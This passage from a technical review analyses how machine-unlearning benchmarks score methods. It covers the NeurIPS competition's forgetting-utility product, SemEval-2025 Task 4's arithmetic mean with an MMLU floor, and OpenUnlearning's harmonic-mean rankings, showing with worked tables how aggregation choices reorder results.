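Triantafillou and colleagues describe the bins as numbered from 1, which would halve every entry in the last column but leave all rankings the same.

Because the points fall so steeply, the photographs that a method forgets best dominate F. Suppose method A reaches an ε of 1.2 on every photograph, so each photograph earns 0.5 points and F is 0.5. Method B reaches 0.3 on half of them and 5 on the other half, for an F of 1.0. B scores twice as high. But on the second half, a simple rule can distinguish B's models from retrained ones with an error rate below 1%, so the people in those photographs would have good reason to prefer A.

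The organisers considered scoring each method by its largest ε instead. They worried that this would be too pessimistic, and they found it hard to separate the methods that way because many had similar worst cases. F doesn't show how the real entries' failures were spread across photographs. An entry called Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4, unlike other top entries, and some photographs were hard for all twelve methods that the organisers examined.

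### What the product lets a method trade away

The two accuracy ratios usually change much less than F. If both accuracies are 90% of the retrained model's, the score is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which a 23% higher F offsets. A method with twice the F of one that matches the retrained model's accuracies would get the same score with both accuracies at 71% of the retrained model's. The product therefore rules out a model with no utility but penalizes moderate losses of accuracy only lightly.

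Accuracy also counts every photograph equally, and one age group is by far the most common in this dataset. A model could get much worse at the rarer age groups without losing much accuracy. The formula also doesn't cap the accuracy ratio at 1, so a method that is more accurate than the retrained model gets a bonus.

### The leading entries

Triantafillou and colleagues analyse seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth-place entry because they could not reproduce it. They give the scores in charts rather than tables, but they describe the methods in detail. Most of the methods first erase, then repair the damage.

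| Entry | How it erases | How it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Pushes predictions on forget images towards equal probabilities, then away from predictions on retain images | Trains on the retain set, in alternation with the second erasing step |
| Kookmin | Resets 30% of the convolutional weights, chosen by their gradients | Trains on the retain set and changes the reset weights faster |
| Seif | Adds random noise to the convolutional weights | Trains on the retain set with extra weight on the most common age group |
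| Sebastian | Resets the smallest 99% of the weights | Trains on the retain set and matches the original model's uncertainty |
| Amnesiacs | Resets the first and last layers | Imitates the original model, then also trains on the retain set |
| Sun | Resets the last layer and adds noise to random layers | Trains on the retain set |
| Forget | Resets random layers, over several cycles | Imitates the original model's predictions |

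Sebastian had the highest F but lost the most once the organisers took utility into account, which is unsurprising for a method that resets nearly the whole network. SCRUB, an earlier method by Kurmanji and colleagues, had high accuracy but a low F. Kookmin and Seif kept high retain accuracy but lost test accuracy, while Forget kept test accuracy better than retain accuracy. Readers cannot tell from a single product which of these losses a method had.

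Several entries beat the best existing methods on both F and the final score. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite even. They tuned the existing methods on the final score, mostly over 27 settings each, whereas the entrants had spent weeks developing their whole methods against that score.

The organisers also tested how well the methods transfer to a second dataset, of handwritten characters. With the original settings, Sebastian was by far the best. After light tuning, some entries still beat the existing methods, but one existing method, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set, outperformed other entries. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan among those they tried. More tuning might have changed this ranking.

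### Cheaper versions of the evaluation

A careful estimate of F takes a very large number of models. After the contest, the organisers compared four versions. For each version, they made 20 estimates to obtain confidence intervals, and each estimate used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models.

| Version | Retrained models needed | Original models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
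| Repeated random draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same models for all estimates | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The same retrained models, one original model | 1,024 | 1 |

The first three versions gave similar values of F and the same ranking. The last one underestimated F for Fanchuan. That method adds no random noise, so its results from a single starting model probably cover too little of the range of retrained models. The contest used this last version, which needs the least compute, with 512 models per group and one estimate. The prizes therefore depended on the only version that the organisers found unreliable.

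A substitute that takes far less computation is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Retrained models classify 85.6% of these photographs correctly. A model given some extra training on the retain set gets 93.6%, a gap of 8 points, and also does badly on F. For other methods the two measures often disagree, and several methods with similar gaps have very different values of F. One likely reason is that a model can match the 85.6% while getting different photographs wrong, or while being right with very different confidence.

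### Three other single scores

Most papers on image classifiers nevertheless compute their single scores from accuracy gaps. In the table, *g* is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the named set, expressed as a fraction.

| Score | Formula | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gap (lower is better) | (*g* forget + *g* retain + *g* test) / 3 | To measure closeness to the retrained model in forgetting and utility together |
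| Tug-of-War (higher is better) | (1 − *g* forget) × (1 − *g* retain) × (1 − *g* test) | To capture the trade-offs between the three |
| Adaptive Unlearning Score (higher is better) | (1 − fall in test accuracy) / (1 + distance of forget-set accuracy from its target) | To combine forgetting with the performance lost since before unlearning |

The Adaptive Unlearning Score uses the original model as its reference. Its target for forget-set accuracy is zero when the forget set is a whole class, and the unlearned model's test accuracy when the forget set is a random sample. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the literature contains little discussion of which of the three to prefer.

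### Two failures with the same average

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth gap to the average, based on an MIA. The MIA figure is the percentage of forget-set images that the attack classifies as absent from the training data. The paper tests two methods that change only the last layer of the network. CF-k continues to train that layer on the retain set, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades. EU-k retrains the layer from scratch. The results below are for a ResNet-50 unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

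| Measure (%) | Retrained | CF-k | Gap | EU-k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forget set | 5.56 | 0.01 | 5.55 | 4.54 | 1.02 |
| MIA, judged unseen | 11.68 | 0.53 | 11.15 | 7.94 | 3.74 |
| Accuracy on retain set | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 95.53 | 4.47 |
| Accuracy on test set | 94.17 | 94.16 | 0.01 | 87.34 | 6.83 |
| **Average Gap** | | | **4.18** | | **4.02** |

CF-k still classifies almost every forgotten image correctly, so it has barely changed the model. EU-k has come closer to forgetting but has lost almost 7 points of test accuracy. A reader who sees only 4.18 and 4.02 would conclude that the methods are about equally good and miss that they fail in opposite ways.

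Both methods have an Average Gap only slightly better than that of a model that had forgotten nothing. Such a model, with zero in the first two rows and the retrained model's accuracy in the others, would have an Average Gap of (5.56 + 11.68) / 4 = 4.31. Readers can't see how little the methods improve on this baseline unless the paper reports it.

The near-tie also depends on including the attack. Without the MIA row, the Average Gap is 1.85 for CF-k and 4.11 for EU-k, so CF-k scores much better despite doing almost nothing. CF-k also scores higher on Tug-of-War, which has no attack term, with 0.94 against 0.88 for EU-k. The same is true of the Adaptive Unlearning Score, at about 0.94 against 0.86, if the original model's test accuracy was the same as CF-k's. All three measures have either two utility terms or one strong one, and a method loses few points for failing to forget a random forget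 set, because even the retrained model gets only 5.56% of it wrong.

With ResNet-18, a smaller network, the Average Gaps are again close, at 4.36 for CF-k and 4.04 for EU-k. Training on random labels fails in a third way but has a similar Average Gap of 4.38, mostly because the attack classifies 28% of the forget set as unseen, compared with 13% for the retrained model. This is over-unlearning, but the gaps are absolute values, so it raises the average just as CF-k's lack of forgetting does.

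With some forget sets, even a model that has forgotten nothing can look ideal. Fan and colleagues also search for the images whose influence is hardest to remove. A ResNet-50 retrained without these images still classifies all of them correctly, so a model that has not forgotten them behaves the same way. On this set, CF-k's Average Gap is 0.01.

### Dividing by a product of losses

*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applies the same unlearning methods to checkpoints from before and after grokking, when a network suddenly begins to do much better on new data long after memorizing its training data. Its Unlearning Efficiency Score divides by the product of two utility losses, so smaller losses should give a higher score.

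Their own results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 illustrate such a quotient. The forget set is half the images in two classes. Here the numerator is the fall in accuracy on the forget set, and the losses are the falls in test and retain accuracy, all in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Method and checkpoint | Fall on forget set | Test loss | Retain loss | Product of losses | Quotient |
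|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher forgetting, after grokking | 31.67 | 0.11 | 9.58 | 1.05 | 30 |
| SCRUB, after grokking | 20.47 | −0.21 | 3.55 | −0.75 | −27 |
| SCRUB, before grokking | 0.01 | −0.05 | −1.65 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights that matter for the forget set, gets a high quotient because it loses only 0.11 points of test accuracy. Its loss of almost 10 points on the retain set hardly counts, since the denominator multiplies the two losses. If the test loss were 0.01 points, the quotient would be 11 times higher. Test accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.60 points across seeds, so chance alone could produce that change or make the quotient negative.

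SCRUB after grokking loses much less on the retain set and gains a little test accuracy. That gain makes the product negative, and the quotient falls to −27, which is lower than the quotient for SCRUB before grokking, even though SCRUB before grokking forgot essentially nothing.

In the last row both losses are negative, so their product is positive. The formula therefore gives the same product for gains of 0.05 and 1.65 points as for losses of the same size. It also penalizes larger improvements. With gains of 0.5 and 5 points, the product would be 2.5 and the quotient about 30 times lower than in the last row for the same amount of forgetting. The Adaptive Unlearning Score avoids these problems because it adds 1 to its denominator, so the denominator is never less than 1.

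"Unlearning accuracy" also means different things in different papers. Liang and Li use it for accuracy on the forget set and count lower values as better. Fan and colleagues use it for error on the forget set and count values closer to the retrained model's as better.

### What the retrained model adds, and what it costs

A retrained model supplies a target for each metric. In the competition, the target for accuracy on the forgotten photographs is 85.6%, so a method gains nothing by pushing that figure to zero. F penalizes over-unlearning as well as weak forgetting, because either makes the unlearned models easier to distinguish from the retrained ones. The gaps in Average Gap and Tug-of-War also grow as a metric moves away from its target in either direction. The accuracy ratios compare a method's utility with that of the retrained model, so they don't penalize the method for accuracy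 that any model would lose with less training data.

Scores that start from the original model take less compute but lack some of this information. The Adaptive Unlearning Score requires an assumed target for the forget set, and it counts every fall in test accuracy as damage, even if retraining would have caused the same fall. The Unlearning Efficiency Score has the same problem with both of its losses.

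F requires hundreds of retrained models, which is infeasible for an LLM. Retraining even one is usually feasible only when the forget set comes in a short last round of training, as in TOFU and MUSE. A developer who wants to remove something from the main training data can't limit retraining to that last round. With hazardous knowledge, it may not even be clear which of the many documents to leave out when retraining.

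The computing needed for the retrained reference is a problem for smaller models too. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking the result takes more computing than retraining. A developer could evaluate a method once and then reuse it, but only with good evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets and new data. The uneven results on handwritten characters are a reason not to assume this.

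In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) look for a substitute for the retrained model because they consider retraining impractical on an image collection as large as ImageNet1k. They reason that an unlearned model should be about as accurate on the forget set as the original model is on similar images it never saw. They also propose RF-JSD, a metric that compares models' output probabilities without a retrained model and has a correlation of 0.92 with the version that uses one. Their reasoning about accuracy requires unseen images that resemble the forget set. It fails when the forget set is an entire class, because the model should then also lose the general features of that class.

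## SemEval-2025 Task 4: an arithmetic mean with a utility floor

The NeurIPS organisers multiplied forgetting by utility, so a model with no utility left would have scored zero. A later competition for language models took an arithmetic mean instead and used a utility floor to exclude models that had lost too much utility. It was part of SemEval, a workshop series in which teams compete on shared language-processing tasks. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results.

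### Three kinds of document and a private test

The organisers collected 393 short stories written by an LLM, 405 biographies of invented people with details such as phone and Social Security numbers, and 589 Wikipedia biographies of real people. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 1-billion-parameter (1B) versions of OLMo, an openly available model, until both had memorized all of these documents. About half of each kind of document is in the forget set and the rest is in the retain set.

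Teams developed their methods on a public portion of the data and submitted code, which the organisers ran on a private portion. A team with access to the private documents could have trained a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone and passed it off as an unlearned model. Each program had one hour to run, enough for ten epochs of gradient difference plus 15 minutes (SemEval, 2024). Only results on the 7B model counted towards the prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500.

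The organisers had no retrained model for comparison. The Wikipedia biographies were already in OLMo's original training data, so a true retrained model would have required repeating that training. The metrics use fixed targets instead.

### How the score works

Final score = (task aggregate + MIA score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task aggregate combines 12 results from tests on the documents themselves. For each of three kinds of document, in both the forget and retain sets, the model completes a text from its opening and answers questions about it. The organisers score completions by word overlap and answers by exact match. They subtract each forget-set result from one, then take the harmonic mean of all 12. One value of 0.20 alongside eleven perfect ones would lower the aggregate from 1 to 0.75.

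The membership inference attack compares Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with similar ones that the model never saw:

MIA score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

An AUC of 0.5 scores 1, and an AUC of 0 or 1 scores 0. Insufficient forgetting and over-unlearning therefore receive the same penalty, and the score does not show which occurred. The sign of PrivLeak, the measure in MUSE, does distinguish them.

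The score on this metric depends heavily on when unlearning stops. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran four standard methods on the 7B model for ten epochs in *LUME*, the paper that introduces the task's dataset. The AUC began at 1.0. With gradient difference, it fell to 0.5 and then dropped below 0.5 after the seventh epoch. The MIA score for such a run rises from 0 to 1 and then falls.

MMLU accuracy has much less influence than the other two components. The 7B model starts at 0.494 and guessing gives 0.25, so losing all of its measurable ability lowers the final score by only 0.08. The MIA score alone can change it by 0.33. As a result, a destroyed model easily beats an unchanged one:

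| Model | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.165 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.417 |

The unchanged model gets no credit for forgetting, and the destroyed model gets none for the documents it should have kept, so the harmonic mean gives both a task aggregate of zero. But the destroyed model predicts all text equally badly, so its MIA score is perfect. The competition had entries close to both extremes. Two teams scored 0.165 with zero on the first two components, and the entry Cyber for AI scored 0.409 with a task aggregate of zero, an MIA score of 0.999 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.229.

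### The 7B ranking under another mean

The official scores below come from the organisers. The harmonic means are calculated from the three published components, and the competition did not use them.

| Team | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
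| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.00 |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |

AILS-NTUA wins under both the arithmetic and harmonic means, but the harmonic mean reverses places two to four. ZJUKLAB came second under the arithmetic mean despite a near-zero privacy score because its task aggregate was the highest of any ranked team. The harmonic mean puts it behind Mr. Snuffleupagus, whose task aggregate is less than half as high. Under the geometric mean, YNU is second at 0.370, Mr. Snuffleupagus third at 0.364 and ZJUKLAB fourth at 0.277.

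No entry in the official top six dominates another, so their order depends on how the organisers weight the components. The winner trails ZJUKLAB on two of the three components, and its lead comes from its MIA score.

The harmonic mean also has a drawback here, because it is zero for all eight of the 14 ranked entries that have an MIA score of zero. These include ishumei-Chinchunmei, with a task aggregate of 0.496, and the entries from the two teams whose models had forgotten nothing measurable. The arithmetic mean at least separates these entries.

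The organisers also publish the 12 results behind each top team's task aggregate, but the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU appear to be swapped. The results in ZJUKLAB's row have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task aggregate, and those in YNU's row have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's.

### The highest score did not win

SHA256 had a higher final score than the winner:

(0.964 + 0.894 + 0.275) / 3 = 0.711

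SHA256's MMLU accuracy of 0.275 is barely better than guessing. The organisers ranked only 7B models with an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's, so they excluded it and gave first place to AILS-NTUA. They introduced this floor to keep out trivial solutions, such as gradient ascent, that wreck the model but score well on the other components.

The utility floor excluded six entries, four of which outscored Mr. Snuffleupagus, the fourth-place team. Without the floor, that team would have come eighth, and three of the entries above it had an MMLU accuracy below 0.25.

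Other rules would also have put AILS-NTUA ahead of SHA256. The harmonic mean does, although SHA256 would still come second. Keeping the arithmetic mean but correcting MMLU accuracy for chance, as Atil and colleagues do, gives AILS-NTUA 0.644 and SHA256 0.630. Using the harmonic mean with the corrected accuracy gives 0.48 and 0.09, a much wider margin because SHA256's corrected accuracy is only 0.03.

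The 75% floor is also more lenient than it appears, because random guessing earns part of the score. The original model scores 0.244 above guessing, and a model at the floor scores 0.121 above it. A team's model could lose about half of the ability that MMLU measures and still qualify.

Any floor between 0.275 and 0.385 would have excluded the same entries, because no entry had an MMLU accuracy in that range. But a floor at 90% of the original accuracy, or 0.445, would have excluded AILS-NTUA by 0.002 and made ZJUKLAB the winner. The organisers do not explain why they chose 75%.

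The organizers also applied the floor unevenly to their own baselines. The SemEval page leaves out gradient ascent and KL minimization because their MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, but it lists gradient difference, which scored 0.348.

### Why the 1B track had no floor

The smaller model was already close to guessing on MMLU before unlearning, with an accuracy of 0.27 (Agrawal and Huang, 2025, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*). Three quarters of that is about 0.20, which is below chance, so the same rule would have been pointless.

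Without a floor, SHA256 came second on this track with a score of 0.652. Agrawal and Huang say their method kept 88% of the original MMLU accuracy. But the resulting accuracy of 0.243 is no better than guessing, so MMLU gives no evidence that the model preserved any ability.

In the 1B ranking, where nothing filtered the entries, the arithmetic mean also let a high MIA score make up for a task aggregate of zero. GIL-IIMAS UNAM came sixth with a task aggregate of zero and an MIA score of 0.98, ahead of YNU's entry, which had a task aggregate of 0.955 and an MIA score of 0.039. Eight of the 24 entries had a task aggregate of zero but an MIA score above 0.8, and all eight finished in the top 15. A floor on retain-set performance would have been a better safeguard on this track, since the model had memorized the retain documents and its performance on them could drop.

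### How a floor affects what teams submit

Teams have little reason to protect MMLU accuracy above the floor. Letting it fall from 0.494 to just above 0.371 lowers the final score by about 0.04, which a rise of 0.12 in the MIA score offsets. An entry that falls below the floor loses its place in the ranking.

Ramakrishna and colleagues saw two clusters of MMLU scores, one on each side of the floor, with most teams above it. They suspected that teams had tuned their methods to stop before utility fell too far. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. If teams had let utility fall as far as the floor allowed, many entries should score just above 0.371. Only one does, at 0.385, while the other 13 ranked entries score at least 0.436. The clusters may instead reflect a difference between methods, with some leaving MMLU scores mostly intact and others causing them to collapse.

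The selection rule could also have contributed to the gap. Each team could submit up to five programs, and the organisers ranked the best one that finished in time and met the floor. A team could therefore submit both cautious and aggressive settings, and an aggressive program that failed the floor would be left out of the results if another one passed. This makes the floor less risky for teams and favours those that use all five attempts.

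The organisers do not report how many programs each team submitted or how much their scores varied. The official page announced a limit of one program per team, but about 100 submissions from 26 teams fits the later rule better. OpenUnlearning later adapted this ranking procedure to compare unlearning methods.

The fifth-placed entry gives more direct evidence that concern for utility influenced teams. In *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Sun and Li (2025) publish scores for all the settings they tried. On the 1B model, training only on the forget set gave the highest scores, but they discarded those settings because of the damage to MMLU performance. They thought such damage went against the organisers' criteria, although this track had no utility floor.

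Their published scores need a correction, however. For a nearly untouched 7B model with an MIA score of zero and an MMLU accuracy of 0.510, they list a task aggregate of 0.170. That is exactly a third of 0.510, which suggests that the task aggregate column already contains the final score, which they then averaged with the other components again. On this reading, their best 7B setting scores 0.53 rather than 0.58, and their collapsed models score about 0.41 rather than 0.54.

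The corrected figures also show that a model can meet the floor despite failing completely on at least one of the 12 document tests. One 7B setting does so with an MIA score of 0.719, an MMLU accuracy of 0.414 and an implied task aggregate of zero. Its final score of 0.378 would have narrowly beaten fourth place if it had transferred to the private data.

### A safe margin that disappeared

A team could also fall below the floor by accident. Agrawal and Huang apply gradient difference only to the lowest layers of the model, where they located factual recall in their tests, and increase the weight of the retain term when performance on the retain set worsens. When they trained these layers in a local run on the public data, MMLU accuracy was 0.410, which would have qualified, but in the official run it was 0.275. They suggest that the method overfitted the private dataset, which was about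 twice the size of the public one, and that larger models need fewer updates.

In their local results for the 7B model, the competition's score also conflicts with their own judgement. Each run trains the listed parts for eight epochs.

| Part of the lowest layers | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.775 | 0.217 | 0.410 | 0.467 |
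| Feed-forward only | 0.572 | 0.010 | 0.477 | 0.353 |
| Attention only | 0.378 | 0.005 | 0.472 | 0.285 |

Training both parts gives the highest final score, but Agrawal and Huang call feed-forward-only training the most effective strategy because it lowers MMLU accuracy much less. They accept a final score 0.11 lower in exchange for MMLU accuracy 0.067 higher, which gives utility far more weight than the formula does.

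### The same system at 0.806 and 0.487

In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model that unlearned too much and another that unlearned too little, then merged the two models' weight changes.

| Model and test | Task aggregate | AUC | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-unlearned, local | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
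| Under-unlearned, local | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged, local | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| Merged, official | 0.944 | Not published | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The merged system scored about as well in the official evaluation as it had locally on two components, and nearly all of the loss came from the MIA score. Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the datasets caused this. Tuning may also have contributed, because they compared five merging techniques and three settings for how many weight changes to keep. Their final scores depend heavily on how close the AUC is to 0.5, and a balance found on one dataset may not hold on another.

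An MIA score of 0.048 means the official AUC was either 0.024 or 0.976. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign that some of the information remained in the model. Over-unlearning is at least as likely, because the official results closely resemble those of the over-unlearned model in the table.

Even the target of 0.5 is not quite right. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.46 for the public OLMo model. That model would score only 0.92, even though it never had the organisers' fine-tuning, which the teams were trying to undo.

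Xu and colleagues also acknowledge damage that the competition's metrics missed. When asked for an invented person's email address, their model repeats the digit 6, which exact match counts as perfect forgetting. But the model gives the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its accuracy on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35. The damage hardly shows in the MMLU score because the organisers compare the probabilities of four given options and never ask the model to write an answer. A floor of 75% of original accuracy on the common-knowledge questions would have excluded the system, which kept only 40%.

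## OpenUnlearning: the same method ranked last and first

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods using SemEval's three-part score, but they took the harmonic mean of the three parts and set no utility floor. They published the ranking with and without privacy. Gradient difference (GradDiff) ranks last when privacy is included and first when it is left out, although its scores on the individual parts are the same in both tables.

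The comparison uses TOFU and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is small enough for a turnaround of about 15 minutes. The OpenUnlearning framework had grown to 13 algorithms by the time of publication, but the ranking covers only eight. Four of them are GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, and these are the others:

| Method | What it trains the model to do on forget-set questions |
|---|---|
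| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the original answer |
| AltPO | Prefer plausible alternative answers, which the model wrote itself, to the original answer |
| UNDIAL | Match its own earlier predictions, with the correct tokens made less likely |

All eight also have a term that protects the retain set.

### Three scores from ten metrics

The memorization score rises as the model forgets, despite its name. It is the harmonic mean of one minus each of four metrics: extraction strength, exact memorization, the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, and the Truth Ratio.

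This Truth Ratio, unlike the one in the original TOFU benchmark, is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct answer and a wrong one. A model with no preference between the two gets 0.5. Even with perfect results on the other three metrics, its memorization score would be 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/0.5) = 0.80, and a model can score higher only by favouring the wrong answer.

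The privacy score comes from four membership inference attacks. All four use the probabilities that the model gives to a text, but in different ways; for example, one uses the plain loss and another uses only the least likely tokens. The attacks need comparable texts that the model never saw, so Dorna and colleagues generated more fictional authors with TOFU's prompts. For each attack, a model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its result matches the retrained model's. The privacy score is the harmonic mean of these four scores.

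Utility is the harmonic mean of TOFU's Model Utility and a fluency score, scaled so that the original model gets 1. The fluency score comes from a classifier that detects gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, which Model Utility does not detect.

### Testing the metrics before the methods

Dorna and colleagues chose the four memorization metrics by testing 12 candidates on TOFU's 10% split. They looked for two properties, faithfulness and robustness.

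A faithful metric separates models that learned the forget-set facts from models that never did. The test used 60 models. Half had learned the facts from the original questions and answers, paraphrases, or biographies. The other half trained on the retain set, sometimes with celebrity biographies or wrong answers to the forget-set questions added. Both halves include different formats, so a metric cannot do well just by detecting a familiar style. The faithfulness score is the AUC for separating the two halves.

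Robustness is about whether a metric's verdict survives changes to the model. Dorna and colleagues drew on about 400 unlearned models and made two kinds of change:

- **Quantization** stores the weights with less precision, here in 4 bits. This adds no knowledge, so if a metric suddenly detects forgotten facts, it must have missed them before. The score is the metric's value before quantization divided by its value afterwards, capped at 1. (The text of the paper swaps the labels for before and after.)
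- **Relearning** trains the model on the forget set again for one epoch. Any model will learn something from this, so the score is the retrained model's rise on the metric divided by the unlearned model's rise, again capped at 1. If the retrained model rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model by 0.4, the score is 0.5. The faster recovery suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than gone.

The robustness score is the harmonic mean of these two results, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. *Open-MMUnlearning*, a 2026 framework for models that also process images, uses the same test. These are the results for eight of the 12 metrics.

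| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Best membership attack | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
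| Worst membership attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The top four metrics became the memorization metrics. Extraction strength and exact memorization are clear choices, but the other two score only 0.01 higher than the next pair. The overall score also hides a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness to relearning. Paraphrased probability has the lowest faithfulness of all 12 metrics and is in the top four because its relearning score is so high. Truth Ratio has the highest faithfulness but one of the lowest relearning scores.

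The choice also depends on how the results are grouped. With one harmonic mean over all three columns, Truth Ratio would fall from third to seventh, with a score of 0.67, and plain probability would replace it among the four.

The four membership attacks have the lowest robustness of all the metrics, between 0.48 and 0.57. Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on them alone, and conclude in their conference slides that no metric is truly faithful or robust. Yet these attacks make up the whole privacy score, on which GradDiff's last place depends.

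### Last at 0.009, first at 0.87

The table below shows ranks in brackets, except where the published figures tie. The arithmetic means were calculated from the three scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) | 0.65 (1) |
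| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) | 0.53 (4) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) | 0.51 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 (2) | 0.55 (3) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 (8) | 0.39 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 (4) | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) | 0.59 (2) |
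| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 as printed | 0.77 |

GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 limits its harmonic mean to about 0.01, three times the privacy score. It would have ranked last even with perfect memorization and utility scores. Under the arithmetic mean, a privacy score of zero lowers a method's overall score by at most a third of a point, and GradDiff ranks second.

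The same limit produces the near-tie between AltPO, IdkNLL, NPO and IdkDPO. IdkNLL has forgotten very little, while the other three have forgotten much more than the retrained model. Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves AltPO up to second place and IdkNLL down to last.

Pareto dominance does not settle which ranking to prefer. SimNPO, RMU, NPO, AltPO and GradDiff are on the Pareto frontier when all three scores are included. Without privacy, RMU drops out because AltPO and GradDiff both beat it on the two remaining scores. SimNPO and GradDiff are on the frontier in both cases, so their order depends entirely on the rule for weighting the scores.

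The reversal also appears in newer results from the same pipeline, which Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) report for several more methods in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*. GradDiff is last again, with an overall score that rounds to zero. Removing privacy from the figures moves GradDiff to first, at 0.87, and drops the paper's own method, ROSU, from first to eighth of 11. RMU scores 0.54 and SimNPO 0.49, so SimNPO's narrow lead over RMU does not reappear.

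### Why over-unlearning wins one ranking and loses the other

The privacy score falls when a method goes past the retrained model, while the memorization score keeps rising beyond the retrained model's 0.31. Dorna and colleagues give the same explanation, writing that GradDiff easily over-unlearns and therefore does best when privacy is left out.

GradDiff's score of 0.97 is well above the 0.80 that a model can reach if it gives right and wrong answers equal probability. Under the published formula, a score of 0.97 means that the correct answer gets, on average, at most about 13% of the two answers' combined probability. A lack of training data about these authors would not explain why the model gives the correct answers such consistently low probability.

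We can also penalize this without the membership attacks. Suppose we replace the memorization score with its closeness to the retrained model's value, 1 − |score − 0.31|, and still leave out privacy. GradDiff's score then falls from 0.97 to 0.34, and its harmonic mean with utility is 0.48, the lowest of the eight. SimNPO leads with 0.99. The original model would get 0.82 by this formula, so the scale would need adjusting before use. But the change shows that GradDiff ranks first because forgetting is rewarded without limit, and that its last place does not depend on the fragile attacks.

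Over-unlearning matters for privacy, but a developer who only wants to remove dangerous knowledge may prefer the ranking that excludes privacy. Some later work uses the two-part score, including *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which leaves privacy out of its headline result on TOFU.

Even for that developer, GradDiff's first place is doubtful because its utility is only 0.79. When Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and called models with substantial losses unusable in practice. Applying that cut-off to the utility column would exclude GradDiff, UNDIAL and RMU, leaving AltPO first in the ranking that omits privacy. However, the original filter used Model Utility alone, while the utility column also includes fluency, so GradDiff, which misses the cut-off by only 0.01, might pass the original filter.

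### The reference score that did not change

The retrained model has an overall score of 0.58 in both published tables. With privacy, that is correct up to rounding:

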